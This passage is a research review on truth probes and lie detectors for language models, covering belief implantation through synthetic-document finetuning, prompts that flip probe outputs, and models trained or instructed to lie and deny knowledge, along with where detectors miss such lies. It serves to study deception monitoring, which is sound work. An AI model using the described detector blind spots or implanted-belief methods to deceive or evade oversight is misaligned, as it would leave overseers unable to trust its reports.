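Whether the documents looked real mattered much less than whether they matched the description and stated the claim directly. Even a notice at the top that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false weakened the model's belief only in the absurd claims. But when the team trained the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true, then removed the instruction, the model did not believe the claim, apparently because it had learned to pretend.

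Implanted beliefs typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. *Layer of Truth* trained linear probes before and after continued pre-training on repeated false claims, and also found that beliefs flip after little exposure.

We can't test whether a probe follows the new belief until we know that the model has it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as checking any other belief, because the model may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* goes further, arguing that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs that one could check.

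Slocum and colleagues therefore tested behavior in many ways. They asked the model for estimates that depend only indirectly on the claim, told it to scrutinize its own beliefs, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Most beliefs taught through synthetic documents held up, though the absurd ones were fragile. Models given the claims in a prompt used them in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Weight editing did poorly throughout.

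### The standard probe follows the implanted claim

The standard probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activations at layer 35. The team trained it on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions based on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. A question might describe a Colombian airline and ask whether the topic is a company or an artist. The team checked that the probe also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements.

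Each implanted claim had 40 multiple-choice questions, with one option matching the claim and the other matching reality. The team ran each question through the model once with each answer and counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false. A probe that labels everything true scores 0%, and one that labels each answer by coin flip scores 25%.

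Requiring both halves makes sense for facts that change. A model that has learned of Shapiro's election should also stop treating Wolf as the current governor, and a probe that follows the model's belief should show both changes. But the measure depends on where the line between true and false is set. If the implanted answer scores 0.9 and the real one 0.6, and both are above the line, the question counts as a failure, even though the order of the two answers has reversed and G would show this.

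The table summarizes the results for training on synthetic documents. The stricter probe in the last column comes from a separate experiment on a smaller model.

| Kind of claim | Example | Standard probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Stricter probe, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Does not reliably follow the most extreme claims | Detects the falsehoods |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly follows the implanted claim | Detects the falsehoods |
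| Before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly follows the implanted claim | Misses three of five |
| After the cutoff | The uprising against Assad failed in December 2024 | Mostly follows the implanted claim | Misses all of them |

The pre-cutoff row is the best evidence that a standard truth probe tracks something stored in the model rather than what is true in the world. Johnson joined LIV Golf, and reports of this were available for the model's original training. After the model was trained further on documents with the opposite story, the probe mostly classified that story as true.

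In an appendix, the team also tested the probe on ordinary question-and-answer conversations. Its output tracked the implanted claims less closely there, and it often classified the false version as true even in the unedited model. The team suggests that the probe doesn't work as well in this format. Because the probe can classify a false claim as true before any training, a score after training is hard to interpret without the score from before.

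### A probe trained to find the falsehoods

An implanted claim could pass the standard probe and still be represented differently inside the model from real knowledge. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues trained "adversarial probes". They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the layer 15 activations for the other 59, labeled by what is actually true, and tested it on the one left out.

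The implanted true claims are an important control because, without them, a probe could learn to detect recent synthetic training and classify any claim implanted that way as false. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow set of synthetic documents changes a model's activations in ways that reveal what the documents were about. When the team left out the implanted true claims, the probes detected more of the pre-cutoff falsehoods, though they still often classified two of the five as true, and they still missed all the post-cutoff falsehoods.

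The team describes the claims that the probes missed as linearly indiscriminable from real knowledge, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. Leaving out one topic at a time tests whether a pattern shared by the falsehoods on the other topics also appears in the one left out. A probe trained directly on the Kansas statements could probably separate "passed" from "rejected" easily, because the two words produce different activations.

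The probe's failure to flag false claims about events after the cutoff is also expected, since Llama 3.1 8B had never been trained on what happened in Syria in December 2024. At best, a probe could have flagged implausible claims, and these were plausible.

The three missed pre-cutoff claims are more informative, since the model could have known the real outcomes, but some of these facts are obscure. One of the five claims is that Jedek, a language spoken in Peninsular Malaysia, died out in March 2022. A model with 8 billion parameters may never have learned whether anyone still speaks Jedek, in which case there was no belief for the new documents to overwrite. Testing the model on each fact before the training would show whether it already had a belief.

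The successful detections don't prove that the model disbelieves the claims either. The team used a sparse autoencoder to see which features an adversarial probe relied on. Some were features for false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as trying to hit a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light, or to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contain many more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly detect that a claim came from texts that called it surprising. A model could learn that people find a claim surprising and still believe it completely.

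### Why the post-cutoff claims are hard to interpret

The post-cutoff claims were easy to believe even before training. The team had picked newsworthy real events, which tend to be surprising, and written false versions in which they didn't happen. For example, "The uprising was crushed" would have seemed likely to most people in 2023. A high probe score for this claim after training may therefore reflect the new documents, or the score may have been about as high before training.

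In an invented example, teaching raises G from 1 to 3 for a post-cutoff claim, an effect of 2, and from −4 to 3 for the Kansas claim, an effect of 7. The standard measure may record a success in both cases, even though teaching changed G much more for the Kansas claim.

More generally, implanting a false answer worked better when the unedited model already gave that answer a higher probability. The log probability of the false option explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of the team's measures. The post-cutoff claims may have been so easy to implant because they were plausible, because the model had no contrary information, or both. Testing surprising claims about post-cutoff events would help to separate these explanations.

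Leaving refusals out of the published rates can also hide much of the change. When the team asked open-ended questions about the events, the unedited model declined to answer about half the time because the events were after its cutoff, while the trained model declined 20% of the time. The team calculated the published rates only from the remaining answers. If each model were asked 100 questions, and 35 of the unedited model's 50 answers and 76 of the trained model's 80 matched the false version, the published rate would rise from 70% to 95%, but the share of all questions would rise from 35% to 76%.

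| | Unedited model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals | 50 | 20 |
| Answers matching the false version | 35 | 76 |
| Share of answers given | 70% | 95% |
| Share of all questions | 35% | 76% |

The rate rises by 25 percentage points if one ignores refusals and by 41 if one counts them. Teaching a model about an event after its training cutoff should move it from having no belief to having one, but the smaller figure leaves out that change, as does a two-way probe. The three-way probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad could in principle show a claim moving from "neither" to "true", but nobody seems to have used it on a model before and after such training.

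It is also unclear what the model learned. The appendix lists all 24 claims, and at least one of the post-cutoff claims labeled "false" describes what really happened in June 2025, when an attacker killed the Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman and wounded another, John Hoffman. The list may give the wrong version of the claim. But if the documents described the real attacks, a probe that classifies the claim as true has not made an error.

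### A prompt can flip the probe too

A system prompt alone flipped the standard probe on most topics. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that truth probes measure stored belief, because the weights were unchanged and the model often gave up the claim when challenged. In the Kansas example, when told to answer according to what it actually believed, the prompted model correctly replied that voters had defeated the amendment. Given the same instruction, the model trained on synthetic documents still said that the amendment had passed.

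Telling the model to scrutinize its beliefs also changed the probe's scores, and it reduced acceptance of the claim much more in the prompted model than in the trained one. The probe's output changed when the prompt asserted the claim and moved back when the prompt cast doubt on it. This suggests that the probe detects what the model treats as true in the current context, which often matches the model's stored belief but can differ from it.

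The probe's training may have contributed to this. The DBpedia prompt about the Colombian airline includes a description of the airline, so the model can pick "company" from that description alone. A probe trained on such questions can learn to recognize the answer that fits the prompt, and a persuasive system prompt changes which answer fits.

Earlier work had already found that truth probes depend on context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes on statements that followed a premise, using two sizes of Llama-2 and two versions of OLMo. For example, the premise might be that four children are playing in water and the statement that the children are wet. They measured

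premise effect = score after the premise − score without it.

They then changed the premise to say the description was incorrect. If the model relies on what the text asserts, the statement's score should move the other way or stay at its no-premise level. If the model relies on its own belief about the premise, the score should be the same whether the text affirms or denies the premise. The same test would work on a stored fact, with "Wolf is in his second term" as the premise.

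The probes generally responded to context, but also to premises that should have made no difference, such as unrelated sentences. Schouten and colleagues also shifted a premise's activations along the truth direction, and their results suggest that this influenced where the later statement fell along it. So the model seems to use the direction when it combines information from the prompt, which would explain why it responds to a system prompt.

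Lampinen, Li and colleagues found reversals of this kind in Google's Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They trained a probe on the "Yes" and "No" answers to factual questions. When they gave the model a prompt saying it was "opposite day", with examples of reversed answers, the probe's outputs reversed too. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give.

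They then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, labeled by the real facts, so that it could no longer rely on the expected answer alone. Even this probe reversed on some questions during longer conversations. In one, the assistant starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Over the conversation, the probe came to rate the false answers to related questions as more factual than the true ones, while its ratings on basic science stayed roughly the same. Gemma hadn't written the assistant's lines, but this made no difference. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

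This makes it less likely that the reversal is due only to one probe's training questions. It also means that a probe result on an outdated fact applies only to the context in which the experimenter measured it. A long conversation about Governor Shapiro might lower the probe's score for Wolf, even if the model would name Wolf again in a new conversation.

### Signs that the model still registers a falsehood

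If a prompt only changes what the model goes along with, its real belief might still be visible elsewhere in the activations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for this belief in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce. They put a false claim in a labeled field of the system prompt, then measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output as the model processed an answer that accepted the claim.

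In the unedited model, these words appeared far more strongly when the prompt contained a claim. A model trained on synthetic documents about one false claim showed the same reaction to other false claims, but not to the one it had learned. The lens can therefore distinguish a claim a model has learned from one it has only read, which the standard probe in *Believe It or Not* mostly failed to do.

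The two studies don't necessarily conflict. One put a single sentence in the prompt, while the other used the best of 20 persuasive prompts, and their models differ in size and developer. The standard probe also uses activations only from the end of a multiple-choice answer, while the lens result is an average over a whole reply. Activations at the end of an answer may show that the answer fits the prompt, while those elsewhere show that it contradicts what the model has learned. Applying both methods to the same prompts would test this.

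Sutradhar and Roger also tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in that field. They trained Qwen on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim in the prompt, and tested it on new claims. The share of replies that used the claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the unedited model to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. The words for falsehood also largely disappeared. The model may now believe what it reads in that field, or it may have learned not to question text there.

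Claims about events after the cutoff were the exception in every behavioral test. On these claims, the new models fell short of a model trained separately on each claim, mainly because they kept attributing the information to the prompt, which was sensible because the prompt was their only source. A model can therefore accept a claim about a later event without treating it as its own knowledge, and a high truth score wouldn't show whether it had done so.

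### When a search result supplies the newer fact

Chat services often deal with outdated knowledge by searching the web and adding the results to the prompt. The weights may then favor Wolf while a retrieved article names Shapiro. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a truth probe's scores in this situation.

Experiments on behavior suggest that the model would usually believe the article over what it had learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues gave their trained models a simulated search result with the real story, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. The unedited model, which had learned the truth, often accepted the false story when the search returned it. Search results had a stronger effect than the same text in a system prompt. The team concludes that authoritative text can sway models toward either the truth or a falsehood, so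 the trained models' return to the truth doesn't show that they had kept their original belief.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave five models a single passage that contradicted what they had learned. Four of them followed the passage in 94 to 100% of cases, and their certainty in their original answers made little difference. The rate may be lower for questions about officeholders, because *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are less likely to follow a passage about a fact that can change.

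Internal measurements suggest that models use partly different processes to answer from a passage and from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* cites 2025 research in which the two kinds of knowledge coexist and pass through largely separate attention circuits. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports an experiment that scrambled a small part of Qwen3-8B's activations in layers 20 to 23. The share of questions where the model preferred the passage's answer fell from 88% to 37% on one dataset of contradictory passages, but only from 98% to 85% on a second dataset. Accuracy on questions about cities, sports and celebrities, which the model had to answer from memory, hardly changed.

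If the old answer remains in the activations next to the new one, a suitable probe might still detect Wolf after the model has read about Shapiro. A standard truth probe would more likely reflect the article. To check, an experimenter could give a model whose training data end in September 2022 two versions of the same article, one naming Shapiro as governor and the other naming Mastriano. Nothing in the training data settles which version is true. If the probe scores whichever name is in the article as true, a high score for Shapiro shows only that the model has read about him.

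## Does a lie detector raise false alarms on honest but outdated answers?

To lie is to assert something one believes to be false, so a false answer can be honest. When Llama-2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, it was most likely making an honest error. By this definition, even a true statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a narrower definition that also requires the statement to be false.

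A truth probe can serve as a lie detector if it scores the model's own answer and raises an alarm when the score is low. Other detectors are classifiers trained directly on honest and dishonest replies. Both should raise an alarm when the model's answer conflicts with its belief. But according to *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), most earlier work conflates lying with hallucination, in which a model invents an answer.

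### Three answers about the governor

If a model whose training data end in September 2022 is asked who governs Pennsylvania and gives the outdated answer "Wolf", a lie detector should not flag it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses nearly this example. The researchers would not expect a mistake caused by a training cutoff to be detectable, and they would limit detection to falsehoods that the model knows to be false.

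A lie detector could still raise a false alarm, because the model's activations may contain signs of doubt or signs that the office was due to get a new holder. The drift probe seems to use the second kind. A warning that an answer may be outdated should be separate from a warning that the model is lying.

Now suppose the prompt tells the model to answer "Josh Shapiro" regardless of what it believes, and the model complies. The answer is correct, so a fact-checker would pass it, but it contradicts the model's stored belief. Under the broader definition, this is a lie, and the detector should raise an alarm.

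Whether the answer is a lie depends heavily on how the instruction is worded. "Josh Shapiro has succeeded Tom Wolf" informs the model, and if the model accepts it, the answer "Shapiro" is honest. The DeepMind team found something similar when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. It was very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise, which the team takes as a sign that the prompt had changed its belief. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. A model that recites a name on request also arguably asserts nothing, just as an actor doesn't lie on stage.

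The third answer is about the November 2026 election. "Shapiro probably won" is an honest guess, but "Shapiro won" is a bluff because it presents a guess as knowledge. The model has no belief about the winner for the bluff to contradict, so the bluff is neither a lie nor honest, and a detector needs a third output for it, as in the three-way probes.

| Answer | True? | Believed? | What it is | Right output |
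|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf", given honestly | no | yes | honest error | no alarm |
| "Shapiro", given on instruction | yes | no | lie | alarm |
| "Shapiro won in 2026", stated as fact | yes | neither | bluff | no belief about the winner |

A model that bluffs about who won an election also implies that it knows who won. If it registers that it doesn't know, that implied claim could be a lie even though the claim about the election isn't. Answering "I don't know" could also be a lie if the model does know the answer.

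### Why the usual tests can't settle it

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often a lie detector flags honest but outdated answers, because researchers build their tests from questions the model answers correctly. Cooney and colleagues prompted models to lie about trivia and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and dropped those questions that the model got wrong.

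The filter makes sense because a model can hardly lie about a fact it doesn't know. But it also removes every outdated belief, so the honest answers in these tests are all correct. A detector that flags any false statement would therefore get the same score as one that flags only lies.

Thresholds have a similar weakness. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that a detector flags 1% of replies to a standard collection of ordinary requests, but that rate may not hold for outdated answers. Suppose a chat service gives 10,000 honest answers, of which 200 are outdated. If the detector flags half of the outdated answers and 1% of the other 9,800, it raises 100 false alarms on the outdated answers and 98 on the rest, so 2% of the answers cause about half of the false alarms.

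### Mistakes that the model endorses

The closest evidence on honest errors is mildly reassuring. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for answers where the truth and the model's own judgment disagree. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each answered every math and film question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. The main analysis included only questions where the model gave a confident judgment on both answers.

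This produced one group of wrong answers that the model endorsed and another of right answers that it rejected. Lu then built a direction in the usual way, from the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers, taken at the end of the answer, before the model had been asked to judge it. If the direction tracked truth, it would rank the rejected right answers higher. But in all eight tests on a subject other than the one used to build it, it ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87.

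Lu also tried to separate the two influences by computing one direction for correctness and another for endorsement. Across subjects, the endorsement direction always predicted endorsement better than chance, but the correctness direction always scored below 0.5 at predicting correctness.

If this carries over to officeholders, the probe should classify "Wolf" as correct and raise no alarm, but classify "Shapiro" as wrong. However, Lu selected questions that the model got right only some of the time, which suggests shaky knowledge. A model trained on thousands of articles about Governor Wolf probably has firmer knowledge of him. The endorsements may also partly reflect how fluent or familiar an answer seemed.

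An older study shows how easily an answer key can hide the distinction. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked why probes and outputs disagree, using two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probability that the model gave to an answer with the probability from a linear probe, and sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
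- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. (The quotation marks are theirs, since they don't claim that the models intended anything.)
- In heterogeneity, the probe and the output are each better on different questions.

On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's outputs were 50% accurate and the probe was 71% accurate. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was under one percentage point. Probes and outputs rarely contradicted each other confidently except on CREAK, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. Liu and colleagues concluded that most disagreements between the two don't resemble lying.

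Their categories depend on which answer is correct, so they can misclassify results when facts change. Suppose a probe tracks the model's stored belief perfectly. If the model honestly answers "Wolf", the probe and the output are both wrong, and the scheme correctly counts this as agreement. But if the model answers "Shapiro" because it was instructed to, the output is right and the probe is confidently wrong, so the scheme records a probe error even though the probe has detected a lie.

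### Invented answers and honest denials

False alarms on guesses are better documented than false alarms on outdated answers. One experimenter built a lie detector for Mistral-7B, a small open model, using the model's activations as it produced facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The detector scores each token from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest). About three quarters of the tokens scored below 0.1 when the model lied on request, and about three quarters scored above 0.8 when it gave facts.

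The experimenter then added questions with no answer, such as what goes into a "Grinmoss Potion", alongside ordinary ones about a Caesar salad. Mistral invented a recipe for the potion, and the detector scored it as a lie. Across 143 questions, invented answers scored so much lower on average than factual ones that a simple threshold might have separated the two. The difference shrank when the questions sounded less like fantasy, such as who wrote a nonexistent book.

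These are false alarms by the definition used here, since the model had no contrary belief about the potion. The detector also reacted to short stories and to correct computer code. The experimenter suspected that it responds to anything other than factual recall. If so, it would flag an invented election result but probably not "Wolf", which the model does recall. On another model, Phi-3, however, the same method scored invented answers about the same as factual ones.

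False alarms can be more likely when a model admits its ignorance. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on questions about hazardous topics, where a model may deny knowing an answer that it has been shown to know. Other denials in the same data are honest but often use identical wording, such as "I do not know the answer".

One detector compares the model's activations in two kinds of role-play. In the first, the model plays characters who know something and deny it. In the second, it plays characters who truly don't know the answer or who give it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the detector flagged 88% of the lies, most of which were denials. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. It had apparently learned to recognize denials. It would probably flag a chat model nearly every time the model correctly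 declined to name the winner of an election held after its training cutoff.

The team's second detector is more promising for post-cutoff events. They collected 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, about private, unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial as the model's reply to every question, then used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the detector's direction. Because the reply was always the same, differences in wording couldn't affect the direction. Questions about real places are also a better stand-in for questions about later elections than questions about invented towns are.

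The table shows how well this direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording. As a baseline, the team tested 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and the last column gives the 97.5th percentile of their scores.

| Model | Knowledge direction, AUROC | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
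| Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 0.62 |

For Gemma, only the opening sentence was the same, and there were just 34 lies. Even some random directions reach 0.73. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so almost anything about the topics can help tell them apart. The questions used to build the direction have the same problem, since a classifier could tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time from the text alone. Al Zami and colleagues therefore treat the direction's success as limited. The direction caught only 21% of the wider set of lies they tested on Llama, at a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers.

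### The true answer and the expected answer

Suppose a truth probe gives "Wolf" a high score when the model honestly answers "Wolf". The probe may have detected what the model believes, or only which answer the model is about to give. Jayabahu studied this ambiguity in a simple game.

The system prompt states that an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes every time, so a probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next. If t is the true value and a is the answer that the rules call for, then

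a = t for allies,

a = 1 − t for rivals.

In games with allies, the labels t (truth) and a (expected answer) are identical, so a probe trained only on those games is the same with either label. More data from allies can't show which of the two it has learned.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it gave every rival a false answer. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on both groups scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second result shows that the activations still contained the information, so the first is not proof that the model had erased or hidden the truth.

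That doesn't mean the model believed it. The prompt states the flag's value, so the second probe may have found a stored copy of the prompt. That probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, including correctly labeled lies, which someone monitoring a real model may not have. Ordinary validation can miss large differences between probes. In a further experiment, on one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on allies, but one scored 0.080 on rivals and the other 0.986.

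Most existing detectors seem to have a related problem. von Klinski and colleagues tested published probes on Llama 3.3 70B with questions where the correct answer breaks an instruction. For instance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the test compares the probe's scores for "[11]" and "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets. They also had the model play characters such as a flat-earther. In the first version of this test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant. In the second, both true and false answers followed the character's prompt. An AUROC near 1 means the probe ranks correct answers higher.

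| Probe | Characters, separate prompts | Characters, same prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All but one of the older probes scored below 0.5 in the last column, and the exception gave reversed results elsewhere. So these probes largely track whether the model obeyed its instructions. In the governor example, they should rate both "Wolf" and an instructed "Shapiro" as honest, because the model did as it was told in both cases. They would raise no false alarm on the outdated answer, "Wolf", but would miss the lie, "Shapiro".

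There is also evidence that detectors pick up the instruction to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. At its working threshold, it flagged only 9% and 2%, respectively, of the lies the models told without being instructed to. However, according to the paper, these lies were subtle, and one disclosed nearly as much as the truthful reply.

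The new probe does better because its training data include questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer. That answer is then the expected one but is still labeled false. The team designed the training data for this purpose, so the probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. But the team kept only facts that the model gets right, so the answers labeled "true" are still the same ones the model believes.

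### What outdated facts can separate

Outdated facts have the opposite strength. They separate truth from belief, but as long as the model answers honestly, its belief and its output are the same. The table shows which name a probe should score higher if it follows the truth, the model's belief or the model's output. (It can follow the truth about Shapiro only if its own training labels supplied the answer.)

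| What the model does | Follows truth | Follows belief | Follows output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly answers "Wolf" | Shapiro | Wolf | Wolf |
| Answers "Shapiro" on instruction | Shapiro | Wolf | Shapiro |

In the first row, a probe that reads belief is indistinguishable from one that reads the coming answer. More honest outdated answers would not change this, so they can't validate a lie detector on their own. A detector that never flags them may be good, or it may never flag any answer the model is about to give. The second row separates belief from the coming answer, but it can't separate truth from the coming answer. A probe that prefers Wolf in both rows is tracking something other than the truth or the coming answer.

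The second row assumes that the model still believes "Wolf" while it answers "Shapiro", which may not be true. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it by reflex. Proving that the model still believes the sky is blue would be circular, because showing that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection.

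They avoided this problem by training 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One type believes that the user is female and denies knowing the user's gender. Its reasoning states the belief, and the team also checked it indirectly, for example by asking for a French translation in which the verb must agree with the speaker's gender. The table compares four detectors on these models and on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

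| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model that reads the written reasoning | not given here | 0.82 |

The last detector had an advantage because the team had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Part of the drop for the others comes from badly placed thresholds. The first probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers. The "Did you lie?" probe did well when the gender denial came from a prompt but poorly when it came from training, which suggests that the training caused the poor performance.

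An indirect check like the French translation would also work for the governor question. While the model is instructed to name Shapiro, one could ask it how old the governor is. If its answer fits Wolf's age, the model probably still believes Wolf is governor, in which case a detector that flags "Shapiro" as a lie is not raising a false alarm.
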